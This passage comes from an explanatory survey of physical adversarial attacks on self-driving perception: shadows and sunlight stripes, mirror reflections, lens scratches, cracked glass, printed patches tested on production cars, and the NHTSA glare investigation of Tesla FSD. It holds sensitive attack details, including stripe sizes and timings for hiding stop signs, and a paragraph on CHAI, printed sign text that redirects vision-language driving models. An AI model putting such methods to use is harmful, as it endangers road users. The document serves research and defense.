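| Accuracy on unaltered signs | 99.63% | 99.56% | 99.00% | 98.91% |

Training the classifier on images with random shadows barely reduced its accuracy and made the attacker's search several times longer, but most attacks still succeeded. A random shadow is usually much less harmful than one chosen by the search, so the training rarely included the worst cases.

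Wang, Mayor and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All*, got much better results by also giving the classifier a second picture showing only the image's outlines. A person recognises a sign mainly by its border and symbols, and their outlines survive under a shadow. The researchers tried two ways of drawing the outlines. One was a standard edge detector. The other compared each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and made it white if it was brighter and black if it was not. A shadow hardly affects this comparison. If a pixel has a brightness of 80 and its neighbours average 60, a shadow that multiplies both by 0.43 reduces them to about 34 and 26, so the pixel stays white. The result changes only along the edge of the shadow.

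They combined the outlines with random-shadow training and ran the original attack on the new German-sign classifier. With average shadows, 78% of attacks failed when the edge detector supplied the outlines, and 77% failed with the other method. With very dark shadows (k = 0.20), 75% and 74% failed, compared with 16% for random-shadow training alone. Accuracy on unaltered signs fell by about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues still consider the defense insufficient for a task as critical as reading traffic signs, since more than a fifth of the attacks succeeded.

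Another approach needs no shadowed pictures during training. In a 2026 study, MohajerAnsari and colleagues had a language model describe each type of sign in words, such as "octagonal red sign". They then trained the network to represent each picture in a way that matched the description of the correct sign, and used the signs' names to teach it which types are similar. The car doesn't need the language model afterwards, so recognition is no slower. On shadowed German signs, this training raised accuracy by 3.3 to 12.5 percentage points, depending on the network, but the networks still misread 24 to 34% of the signs.

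The same study found that common image filters mostly lowered accuracy. JPEG compression and a filter that smooths out isolated pixels did so on shadowed German signs for all four networks, by as much as 12.8 points. This is plausible because such filters remove fine noise, while a shadow is a large, uniform area. Adjusting the contrast raised accuracy by 3.0 and 4.5 points for two of the networks and left it almost unchanged for the other two.

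A car could also compare the sign with older pictures of it. Etim (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, added simulated shadows to Google Street View pictures of five American signs, and LISA-CNN misread all five. The version trained with random shadows still misread three. When LISA-CNN also classified three older Street View pictures of each sign and the answer was chosen by majority vote, all five answers were correct.

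The method almost guarantees that result, since three correct readings always outvote one wrong one. The same vote would overrule a real change, such as a new speed limit, and a newly installed sign has no older pictures. Etim suggests the system could issue a warning in such cases, but the car would still have to decide which sign to obey.

### Stripes of sunlight on the road

Shadows can also cover or break up lane markings in a camera image, and some lane-detection systems try to remove shadows before looking for lines. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* describes an attack that uses the light inside a shadow. An opaque canopy beside the road casts a large shadow across the lane, and two slots in the canopy let through narrow stripes of sunlight, which the paper calls "negative shadows". Lane detectors mistake these stripes for painted lines, so this is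 a creation attack.

The paper attributes the effect to shadow-handling software that relies too heavily on brightness. The software treats a bright area inside a shadow as unshaded road or paint and leaves it in place. A simpler explanation may be that a long bright stripe as wide as a lane marking looks much like a lane marking.

The researchers searched for the most effective stripe length, width, position and angle using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates. All three lane detectors they tested made mistakes when a stripe was about as wide as a real marking, more than 10 metres long and nearly parallel to the lane. Short or narrow stripes often failed when they were only slightly brighter than the surrounding shade.

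In closed-loop simulations with openpilot, a single false line did not make the car leave its lane. The software treated the space between the false line and the kerb or a real marking as drivable, but this did not change the car's path, and the software then relied on the real lane or the kerb again. With two parallel stripes, the software treated the space between them as a lane and ignored the real one. The simulations covered a missed left turn, a drift into oncoming traffic and a drift off the road, at speeds from 10 to 60 mph. With stripes 35 metres long, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 15 combinations of scenario and speed (93.33%).

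They then moved a comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot, along a model road 1.65 metres long. Openpilot made its first error sooner when the stripes were brighter. With 757 lux on the stripes, the error came after about 10 centimetres, compared with 64 centimetres at 40 lux.

Finally, the researchers installed the device in a Honda Civic and marked out a lane in a private area. Sunlight through a canopy cast two stripes that led away from the lane at about 6 degrees. Openpilot first took one stripe for a lane marking, then the other, and steered the car between them into cardboard barriers. Unlike the sign experiments, this test showed a real car acting on a false image. But according to the paper, the marked lane was only 1.6 metres wide, about half the width of an ordinary American lane and narrower than the car. Unless that figure is a mistake, the car could not have stayed within its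 lane even without the attack. The paper reports no success rate for the test.

The attack depends on the sun, the weather and the direction of the road, and a human driver might intervene. In the study with simulated drives, participants failed to report the stripes in 80% of trials on a clear day and 85% on a wet road. They raised no alarm in 86% of clear-day drives without stripes. However, the simulated car drove at only 5 to 6 mph and didn't react to the stripes, whereas in a real attack the driver would feel the car turning.

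Simple image filters gave little protection here too. The strongest JPEG compression removed 39 to 45% of the false lines but visibly damaged the picture. A tracker that predicts each lane's position from earlier frames prevented 58.5 to 68.0% of the errors. It can't be expected to prevent every error, because the stripes stay in place on the road, as painted lines do. Cars at Level 3 and above should be less vulnerable, according to the paper, because they can compare the lines they detect with a detailed lane map.

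## Do reflections, weather, leaves and damaged glass mislead cameras too?

Glare, reflected sunlight, dirt, raindrops and damaged glass also affect cameras. These disturbances are usually accidental, but an attacker can imitate them, and a computer can search for the most harmful version. Researchers often call all of these "adversarial", although a success rate means something different in each case.

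### One leaf, three success rates

Suppose a classifier misreads a speed-limit sign when a leaf is stuck in one of the worst 5% of places on it. If one sign in 1,000 has a leaf on it, leaves cause one misreading in 20,000 signs. This is the figure that matters for everyday safety, and it depends on both the classifier and how common such leaves are.

An attacker who sticks a leaf on a sign at random succeeds in 5% of attempts, regardless of how rarely leaves end up on signs naturally.

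A program could also paste the leaf into a picture of the sign at N different places and count a success if any of them causes an error. With an error probability p for each place, and if the places were independent, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − p)^N

For p = 5% and N = 100, this is 99.4%. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring places tend to give the same result, but it would still be far above 5%. Such a rate shows that a harmful position almost always exists, but not that a leaf is likely to land there. An attacker would have to place the leaf accurately and hope that it stayed.

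A single leaf also covers little of a sign. A leaf 10 centimetres across covers less than 2% of a 75-centimetre sign, or about 14 pixels in the 32-by-32 pictures used by the classifiers in the shadow experiments. The stop-sign stickers of 2018 were opaque like leaves, but the attacker could choose their size, shape and shade.

### Sunlight from a mirror

Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h when a round mirror reflected sunlight onto it. They also mention retroreflective patches, which disturb sign recognition only at night, when a car's headlights shine on them.

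*RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) added a search for the most harmful reflection. A colour filter and a cut-out give the reflected light its colour and shape. In the simulation, the shape's corners lie on a circle, so a few numbers can describe its position, size, corners, colour and transparency. The program adjusts these numbers with the same kind of black-box search as the shadow attack until the classifier gives a wrong answer.

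On 200 pictures of stop signs, every shape from triangles to hexagons fooled GTSRB-CNN every time. For LISA-CNN, the success rate rose from 68.5% with triangles to 97.5% with hexagons, possibly because hexagons cover more of the sign. The researchers also attacked six general-purpose classifiers with 1,000 everyday pictures, and each shape succeeded at least 97% of the time. Hexagons designed for one of these classifiers fooled the other five only 44 to 64% of the time.

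All these figures come from edited images, and the way the program draws the light may flatter the attack. The usual formula for a half-transparent shape is

new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · colour value

where α is the strength of the colour, which Wang and colleagues limited to 0.7. If a pixel has a blue value of 200 and the shape a blue value of 50, the result is 95. The shape has darkened the pixel, whereas real light from a mirror can only brighten it.

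For the physical test, the researchers printed six of the everyday pictures, shone light of eight colours on them and photographed them from two metres away. Three classifiers each misread 81.25% of the 48 photographs taken in reflected sunlight and 87.5% of those taken with a flashlight. The identical rates are surprising, since the attack had transferred much less well in the digital tests. Some of the prints may have been hard to recognise anyway, and the researchers report no error rate for the prints without the coloured light. The paper shows examples of real light on traffic signs but gives no rate for them. None of the tests involved an object detector or a moving car.

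A mirror's main advantage is that it works in daylight. A flat mirror can nearly double the light on a sunlit sign, while a projector would need about 19,000 lumens to do the same at noon. But the sun moves a quarter of a degree per minute, so light from a fixed mirror five metres away would slide across the sign at about two centimetres a minute. At that distance, the edges of the reflected shape would also be blurred across more than four centimetres. Wang and colleagues expect the attack to fail in fog and rain.

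### Drops and cracks near the lens

A raindrop on a sign and a raindrop on a camera have very different effects. The camera focuses on the distant road, so anything on the glass in front of it is badly out of focus. For a lens opening of width A, a small spot on the glass at distance d from the opening affects a patch of the scene about

w = D · A / d

wide at a distance D. This follows approximately from the defocus formula in the scratched-lens study by He and colleagues. Their lens had an opening of 3 millimetres, with a cover 13 millimetres away. At 20 metres, a tiny spot on that cover would affect a patch 4.7 metres wide. On a windscreen 5 centimetres from the same lens, it would affect a patch 1.2 metres wide.

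A drop close to the lens bends light from a wide area, blurring or distorting whatever is there, so it doesn't look like a drop in the picture. A drop or crack farther from the lens disturbs a smaller area more sharply. An attacker imitating rain would have little control over the result, because drops run, merge and dry, and wipers clear them from the windscreen.

Cracked glass is a longer-lasting problem. In *Fractured Glass, Failing Cameras*, Prabhakar, Girnar and Kusari found in two experiments that real broken glass can make detection networks fail. They then simulated the damage for a larger study, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their program divides the glass into a mesh of small triangles, calculates the stress in it and generates cracks based on that stress. A rendering program then calculates how the cracks would look.

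The researchers applied the simulated cracks as filters to pictures from two collections of driving scenes, KITTI and BDD100K, and one of everyday scenes, MS-COCO. They measured how often three detectors missed important types of object. Two of the detectors, YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, use convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small neighbouring areas. The third uses a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly.

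Although the study's title includes the word "adversarial", the cracks come from a model of how glass breaks, not from an attacker's choice. The detectors' failure rates apply only to pictures with a crack, so estimating the danger on the road would also require knowing how often people drive with a crack in front of the camera. How realistic the filters are also depends on focus, because the same crack looks sharper on a windscreen than on a lens cover.

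Prabhakar and colleagues also measured how much the filters changed the overall statistics of the pictures. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log(P(i) / Q(i))

which compares how often each value i occurs in two sets of data, P and Q, and is zero if the two sets have the same distribution. The filters caused no significant shift by this measure. A car that checked only such overall statistics might therefore not notice that its view was cracked.

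### Scratches made by chance and by design

He and colleagues compared scratches chosen by a search with random ones, which makes their study especially useful for distinguishing accidents from attacks. These scratches turn a bright light into a streak that distorts a network's distance estimates.

The researchers simulated two scratches at a time on 892 daytime and nighttime frames from nuScenes. The table shows the nighttime results. The first column of figures gives each network's average error without scratches, as a percentage of the true distance. The other columns show how many percentage points the scratches added to or subtracted from that error.

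| Network | Error without scratches | Random scratches | Scratches chosen to make the car seem closer | Scratches chosen to make it seem farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | −11.2% | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | +13.9% | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | +2.9% | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

With MonoDepth2, a car 20 metres away would seem about 18 metres away without scratches, 16 with random scratches and 12 with the most harmful ones. Searching for the most harmful scratches therefore makes a large difference, though not in every case, since random scratches caused almost as much error in MonoDepth2 as scratches chosen to make the car seem farther away.

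The figures for random scratches are averages, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel out. They don't show how bad the worst accidental scratch would be. Estimating everyday risk would require the full range of errors and a sample of scratches from cars in use.

Networks that detect vehicles in three dimensions were harder to mislead. The chosen scratches changed their distance estimates by at most 8.5 percentage points, and random ones by at most 1.3. By day, however, the chosen scratches made the networks miss 5 to 8% of the vehicles they had otherwise detected.

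An attacker has to make the scratches before knowing which cars the victim will meet. When He and colleagues tested scratches on new scenes with vehicles in similar positions, between 24% and 92% of the original effect remained, depending on the network, the time of day and the direction of the error.

They then engraved scratches chosen in simulation on real acrylic and glass covers. Two cameras, one with a clean cover and one with a scratched cover, filmed a white SUV driving towards them. The scratches changed the distance estimates most when the SUV was between 15 and 30 metres away. In the most extreme case, md4all's estimate was about 26 metres through the scratched cover and 20 through the clean one. At night, with the SUV's lights off, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by only 0.1% for md4all and 1.6% for the 3D detector OVM3D.

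The cameras were stationary in these tests. If two cars approached each other, each travelling at 30 mph, the distance between them would shrink from 30 to 15 metres in just over half a second. At night the effect also depends on headlights, which are visible to a camera on oncoming cars but not on the car in front.

A separate test with the SUV parked shows how hard it can be to distinguish an attack from ordinary glare. When the headlights shone straight at the cameras, OVM3D missed the SUV in every frame through the scratched cover and in 6.1% of frames through the clean one. With the high beams on, it missed the SUV in every frame through both covers, because the light alone was enough to hide the car.

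Adding a second camera may not solve the problem. In a test by He and colleagues, scratching one side of a commercial stereo camera made it report a surface about 2 metres ahead when the real one was 21 metres away. Software that removes flare reduced the distance errors of single-camera networks, but it could also remove real details. Retraining a network on scratched pictures did not stop the attack, because the researchers could search for new scratches that fooled the retrained network.

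### Glare, fog and dust in ordinary driving

Cars on sale also have trouble with poor visibility when nobody attacks them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has been investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) for this reason since 17 October 2024. FSD is a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision and perceives the road only through cameras. The investigation is about whether Tesla's software detects when the cameras can't see well and warns the driver.

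NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD in poor visibility began with four crashes. By 18 March 2026 the number had risen to nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the fatal crash, on an Arizona highway in November 2023, a Tesla using FSD hit a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese news article about Tesla's settlement with her family.

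In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has said publicly that a method it calls "direct photon counting" eliminates the camera's problems with glare.

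The agency then moved to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will include six more recent incidents, according to a second NHTSA document with the same title. This step means NHTSA has found enough evidence to suggest that the problem may be real and significant, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. NHTSA has not yet concluded that the cars have a defect.

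The latest known official step is NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how far FSD can see in fog, smoke and glare, and why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also requests records about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla had until 12 August to reply. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a reply, a recall or an end to the investigation, so the only known remedy is Tesla's own update.

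The crashes are strong evidence that ordinary light and dust can make a camera-based system in production cars fail, and that the car may not detect the failure. They don't provide a failure rate, because NHTSA collected data on crashes but not on drives when FSD handled glare or the driver took over in time. The agency also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. In July, it asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but it still couldn't tell from that how many of those miles were in glare or fog. Ordinary rain and darkness are largely outside the investigation, because a car can deal with them using its wipers and headlights.

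The investigation provides even less evidence about attacks. The sun can shine into a car's cameras for minutes, while an attacker would have to keep a light aimed at a small moving lens. NHTSA's findings also concern missed vehicles and late warnings, which resemble the results of a hiding attack. They aren't evidence that someone could make the same cars see a false sign or mistake a real sign for a different one. But they do suggest that an attacker might be able to hide an object by shining a bright enough light into the camera, without a carefully designed pattern.

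### Could an investigator recognise an attack?

After a crash, people might not suspect an attack if the disturbance looked natural, and if they did, the attacker could claim it was an accident. Scratches have this advantage over stickers on the lens, according to He and colleagues. An unfamiliar sticker is evidence of tampering, but a scratch looks like wear, and people may mistake the streak it causes for flare from a dirty lens. Gupta and Passerone describe an attack outside the car, in which a patch of false dirt on the road made a lane-keeping system steer left. Such a patch can look like wear from a distance, but it stays on the road for investigators to examine.

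A car's own records can help investigators reconstruct a crash. For each crash, NHTSA asked Tesla for video, logs, the data recorder's contents, the warnings given and the car's planned path. If the video showed a green hexagon on a stop sign, it would be hard to explain as a chance reflection. A white patch of sunlight or a streak across the picture would be much less suspicious, and the records would not show who had caused it.

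Investigators could also test a damaged lens cover. They would have to recreate the lights at the scene, because He and colleagues found almost no effect with the headlights off. If the cover then caused a large error, the next step would be to compare it with accidental scratches. In terms of probability,

odds of an attack after the test = odds before the test · P(error | attack) / P(error | accident)

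Suppose one damaged cover in 10,000 is the result of an attack, and 90% of deliberate scratches but only 1% of accidental ones cause such a large error. Finding such an error makes an attack about 90 times more likely than before, but an accident is still about 110 times more likely than an attack. Investigators would need other evidence, such as tool marks or the same pattern of scratches on several cars from one garage.

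Anyone investigating an attack would first have to identify the crash. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying all the relevant FSD crashes. If a manufacturer can't reliably identify crashes caused by ordinary glare, it could easily miss one caused by a light that someone aimed deliberately.

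## Do the attacks work on cars people can buy?

Most researchers test camera attacks on vision models they downloaded or trained themselves. The vision model in a production car may react differently, and the car's other software may filter or store what it detects. By 2024, a few groups had tried adversarial signs on production cars, but each had used only one vehicle model, sometimes an unnamed one. Wang and colleagues presented the first large study at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tested printed attacks on the traffic sign recognition of four vehicle models from leading brands in the United States.

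### Three printed attacks on four cars

The researchers used two American signs, the stop sign and the 25 mph speed limit, and reproduced three attacks from earlier papers. RP2 is the method behind the 2018 stop-sign stickers, while SIB (2019) and FTE (2022) were designed for object detectors. All three use a computer to optimise the pixels of a patch or poster. Most of the tests used hiding attacks.

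The attacks were black-box, meaning the researchers did not know the cars' perception models. They designed the patterns on two publicly available surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on the patterns also working on the cars.

The researchers ran the tests on a rooftop on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, using a light meter to make sure the ambient light stayed between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Of the 30 combinations they tried, 28 had no effect and the other two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6%.

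The two successes may matter more to an attacker than the 6.67% average, which is the chance of success for someone who picks one of these combinations at random and cannot test it first. Cars of the same model usually run similar software, so a pattern that always works on one may work on thousands. An attacker could rent such a car and try different patterns until its display showed the wrong result.

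Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests cover at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They disclosed their findings to the manufacturers and agreed to keep the models anonymous. They list five models, one of which they did not test, so readers can't match a result to a car. No manufacturer is known to have commented publicly on the study.

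### A car that remembers signs

Wang and colleagues also noticed that a car's display could keep showing a sign after the camera stopped detecting it. In three of the four cars, the sign disappeared from the display only when the car no longer needed to react to it, for example after passing the sign's position. They call this spatial memorisation.

With spatial memorisation, a stop sign that the car detects 30 metres away stays in memory for all 30 metres. This helps when a lorry blocks the camera's view of the sign, or when the sign leaves the picture before the car reaches the stop line. Trackers in open-source driving software drop objects much sooner, and at 30 mph Apollo's does so after about four metres without a detection.

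The memory can also distort test results. If a sign from the previous run is still stored, a hiding attack will seem to fail and a creation attack will seem to succeed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend moving the car away from the test site after each run and checking that its memory is clear.

### From a share of frames to a share of drives

This memory is the reason why an attack that works half the time in each of five stretches of road hides a sign in only 3% of drives but creates one in 97%. On a real approach, the chance of success varies from stretch to stretch. If it is x₁ in the first stretch and x_m in the last, and the stretches are independent, a hiding attack succeeds over the whole drive with probability

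x₁ · x₂ · … · x_m

Memory can therefore explain much of the gap between the original papers and the tests on cars. A hiding attack that transferred perfectly and worked 51.6% of the time in each of five stretches would succeed in only 3.7% of drives, so the low rate on the four cars doesn't prove that the patterns transferred badly. But memory can't explain the whole gap, because one of the cars did not show this behaviour.

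The formula also explains why hiding attacks can fail even when the attacker knows the model. RP2 was one of the white-box attacks that fell to 6.6% or less when Wang and colleagues accounted for memory. Such attacks often work well from far away and badly close to the sign. The following figures are invented to show the effect:

| Distance to the sign | Sign stays hidden in this stretch | Sign has stayed hidden so far |
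|---|---|---|
| 30–24 m | 100% | 100% |
| 24–18 m | 95% | 95% |
| 18–12 m | 80% | 76% |
| 12–6 m | 50% | 38% |
| 6–0 m | 15% | 5.7% |

The attack works in 68% of the stretches on average but in only 5.7% of drives. Most of the failures happen in the last two stretches, so improving the attack at long range would hardly help.

The stretches are not fully independent, because the same print, light and camera affect all of them. Suppose an attack always works in sunshine and never under cloud, and half of all days are sunny. Its success rate is then 50% per frame and also 50% per drive, whether it hides a sign or creates one. So a 50% rate per frame does not always lead to 3% or 97% per drive. Even so, a hiding attack's success rate per drive cannot be higher than its rate in its worst stretch, which would be 15% in the table, and a creation attack's cannot be lower than its rate in its best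 stretch.

The formula for hiding can also be too strict. It counts an attack as failed if the car detects the sign in the last few metres, although the car may by then be too close to stop for a stop sign. The car can still obey a speed limit sign that it reads at the last moment.

### Brief projections and moving shadows

Wang and colleagues tested only printed patterns, so applying their findings to light and shadows is an inference. Memory should help an attacker who projects a false sign for a moment. The Tesla in the phantom experiments needed to see a false stop sign for only about 0.4 seconds. If a car with spatial memorisation detects such a sign from 30 metres away at 30 mph, it is still about 24 metres from the sign's position when the light goes off. It would keep the false sign in memory for the remaining 1.8 seconds, while a driver would see nothing on the road. It isn't publicly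 known whether Tesla's cars are among the three that remember signs.

Light that hides a real sign would have to work for the whole approach, or at least until the car is too close to stop in time. A camera recording 20 frames a second takes about 45 frames while the car travels 30 metres at 30 mph. In the infrared tests by Zimmer and colleagues, the detector still found the sign in about a fifth of the frames at 10 km/h. A few of those detections might be enough for a car to store the sign.

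To make a classifier mistake one sign for another, a shadow has to suppress the correct reading and produce a false one. In the digital tests by MohajerAnsari and colleagues, a shadow caused errors in at least 29 of 30 frames in 52.3% of sequences. If a car stored the right sign after a single correct frame, the attack would succeed on at most 52.3% of approaches to the sign. If the car needed two correct frames, it would succeed on at least 52.3%. The outcome also depends on what a car does when it reads two different speed limits from the same sign, a case the formulas for hiding and creation do not cover.

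A shadow may also come too late if it moves onto a sign after the car has read it. The timed shadows that Zhong and colleagues simulated lasted long enough to cover a car's whole approach to the sign.

### Later tests on production cars

The strongest later result is from 2025, when Ma and colleagues' DiffSign posters made two production cars display a false sign in 97% of runs. One of the cars doesn't recognise stop signs, so the researchers mainly used a 5 km/h limit sign. They also used a "children crossing" sign on another car. A person in the back seat recorded what the displays showed.

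The contrast with the earlier 6.67% has several possible causes. DiffSign is a creation attack, so the car's memory helps the attacker. Ma and colleagues expect memory to raise the success rate to 100% per approach even at night, although they tested the production cars only in sunshine. DiffSign also transfers much better between detectors than SIB, one of the older attacks that Wang and colleagues reproduced.

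The two studies may also have tested different cars, but neither names its models. Ma and colleagues say they withheld the brands because of the disclosure process, and no public reply from the manufacturers is known. They also acknowledge that two systems and two types of sign are a narrow basis for general conclusions. The studies aren't fully independent, since two researchers worked on both.

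In March 2025 a cruder test received much more attention. Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, released a video in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a styrofoam wall painted like the road ahead. This was a hiding attack that used an ordinary picture instead of an optimised pattern. The OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classifies the test as a hazard because it damaged only the wall but could plausibly lead to harm on a real road.

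Tesla owners objected to Rober's test. According to *Tesla FSD v13 passes the ‘painted wall test’ while FSD v12 fails* (2025), an article on the enthusiast website Tesla Oracle, the car's display showed that he had switched Autopilot on only in the last moments. Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the test with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) switched on. His Cybertruck, running version 13, stopped just before the wall. A Model Y with the older HW3 computer failed the test, as Tangermann reported in *Someone Else Tested Whether a Tesla Will Really Crash Into a Wall*.

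These demonstrations give no success rate. The two vehicles also had different computers and software, so the test doesn't show which difference made the Cybertruck stop. Still, the test shows that a result from one Tesla may not apply to another on the road at the same time. The results of the traffic sign studies may also stop applying, because a software update could remove a weakness or introduce a new one.

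Researchers have continued to develop new printed attacks in 2026, but mostly without production cars. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to make stereo cameras misjudge the distance to real obstacles. A stereo camera calculates distance from

Z = f · B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the two lenses and d the disparity, the number of pixels by which an object's position differs between the two pictures. With a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object with a disparity of 4.2 pixels is 20 metres away. If the pattern makes the software measure 2.1 pixels instead, the object appears to be 40 metres away. At that range, an error of about two pixels is enough to double the distance.

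On a commercial stereo camera, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were. In real driving, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack worked at up to 40 km/h. These results go further than those of most laboratory attacks, but the ZED2 is a component that developers build into their own systems, so they don't show what a car on sale would do.

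Another new attack, CHAI, prints commands on signs to target driving systems that use a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text. A computer optimises the sign's wording and appearance. CHAI succeeded in 81.8% of simulated driving tests, according to The Drive. In a hallway, a small robotic vehicle followed a "Proceed Onward" sign, although its model's output also mentioned a possible collision. The attack depends on a model that treats written words as instructions, so it wouldn't work on an ordinary sign detector.

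There is no known published test of an optimised pattern on a commercial robotaxi. Robotaxis are harder to study than private cars because researchers can't buy them, and passengers usually see only a simplified picture of what the system detects.

### Deliberate deception on public roads

As of early December 2026, there is no known public record of anyone attacking a stranger's car on a public road with an adversarial pattern, projected image, shadow or injected light. The known cases are experiments and demonstrations. The lack of records is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because victims may not recognise one and databases such as the OECD's depend on news reports.

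In the closest case, Jason Carr, who makes online videos in Arizona, wore a T-shirt with a picture of a stop sign in front of Waymo's driverless cars, and they stopped. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024) lists this as a hazard and mentions no harm. Carr tried again from the pavement after some viewers thought the car had stopped because he seemed to be stepping into traffic, and the car still stopped, according to Carscoops. At night it stopped only some of the time, perhaps because the shirt reflected less light than a real sign.

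The shirt shows that lidar doesn't rule out every false sign. Waymo's cars have lidar, which can expose a projected pedestrian, but the picture on the shirt was on a solid object at a plausible distance, and it was flat like a real stop sign. It is debatable whether the car made an error, since road workers and school crossing guards hold up stop signs, and a car that ignored every sign carried by a person would be dangerous. Carr didn't need to know anything about Waymo's model, because he used a recognisable picture of a sign, not an adversarial pattern.

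People have also stopped robotaxis on purpose with real objects. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported on a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel, which posted a video encouraging people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty driverless cars. In 2026, a man in Denver blocked dozens of Waymo cars with his own car, surrounded them with cones and threw eggs at them, according to *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). Waymo put the total cost at about $2,000 and said it works with the police on such incidents. The district attorney's office did not press charges because it saw no damage, but it was collecting evidence and looking for a legal way to stop him.

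A cone in front of a car is a real obstacle and the car is right to stop for it, so these are not attacks on perception like those in the other experiments. They do suggest why nobody is known to have used an adversarial pattern to stop a robotaxi, since a cone does the same thing without a surrogate model or a printer. A pattern would be more useful to someone who wanted to make a car miss a sign, or to make it brake while staying out of sight themselves. Attacks meant to make a car miss a sign failed most often in the tests on production cars.

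## When does a perception error become dangerous driving?

The traffic-sign tests on production cars recorded what the display showed. A wrong sign on the display is harmless unless the car acts on it. Several pieces of software between the camera and the brakes can prevent that, though some can also make an error worse.

### The path of a wrong frame

Suppose a detector reports a car on an empty road in a single frame. Many automated vehicles compare the camera's objects with those from lidar or radar, a step called sensor fusion, and may drop an object that only the camera detects. Even if the false car passes this check, a tracker like Apollo's won't start a track without four consecutive detections. A single missed detection is also harmless, because the tracker keeps an object until it has been missing for six frames in a row.

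An error that lasts longer reaches the prediction module, which estimates where other road users will be in the next few seconds. In their 2025 survey of how errors spread through the whole system, Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe two ways Apollo limits the effect. It smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and it may make no prediction for an object that barely moves. One published attack places objects around a parked car so that small errors in its measured position lead other cars' software to predict that it will drive off. This attack would probably fail against Apollo, which would not predict any movement for a parked car.

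Prediction can also enlarge an error. If a distant car seems to drift sideways by 10 centimetres per frame, at 20 frames a second, it appears to move sideways at 2 metres per second. A predictor that projects this movement 1.5 seconds ahead will place the car 3 metres to the side, nearly the width of a lane, and the planner may brake for a car that never left its lane. The drift has to be steady, though, and Zhang, Luo and colleagues cite an experiment in which sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

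The planner's response to a perception error depends on the scene. A false obstacle directly ahead would make it brake almost anywhere, but a misread speed limit changes nothing if the car is already driving slowly behind a lorry or takes the limit from a map.

### Six frames at the right moment

A car that brakes with a constant deceleration a from a speed v needs

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. The table assumes 20 frames a second and uses two braking rates from the 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, one hard and one gentle.

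| Speed | Distance covered in six frames | Stopping distance at 6 m/s² | Stopping distance at 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 3.4 m | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 4.7 m | 20 m | 36 m |

Suppose a car is driving at 30 mph, has been tracking a stop sign for some time, and brakes hard at the last possible moment, 15 metres before the stop line. For simplicity, suppose also that the sign stands at the line. To make the tracker drop the sign by then, the attacker has to hide it for 0.3 seconds, in every frame between 19 and 15 metres from the line. If the detector finds the sign again immediately afterwards, the tracker needs four frames to start a new track, so the car begins to brake at 13 metres and crosses the line at about 11 mph.

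The same six missed frames at 30 metres would have no effect, because the car would have time to detect the sign again. Missed frames in the last few metres also have little effect, because the car is already braking and has almost stopped. Each tenth of a second of delay between the camera and the brakes adds 1.3 metres to the stopping distance.

A car that can brake only gently is easier to attack. At 30 mph it needs 26 metres to stop, so the attacker only has to hide the sign while the car is farther away than that, when the sign is small in the picture and hard to detect even without an attack.

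### Five attacks that never caused a violation

Until 2023, researchers had judged object-hiding attacks almost entirely by the share of frames in which a detector failed. Wang and colleagues were the first to measure systematically whether these attacks would make a car run a stop sign.

Researchers tested three printed attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, in five combinations with four detectors. They filmed full-size printed signs at the roadside and calculated how often each detector found them in each distance band, using at least 400 frames per band. They then simulated the driving in SVL, where a car approached a stop sign and the program randomly removed detections to match the rate measured at each distance. A tracker, Apollo's planner and openpilot's speed controller processed the remaining detections.

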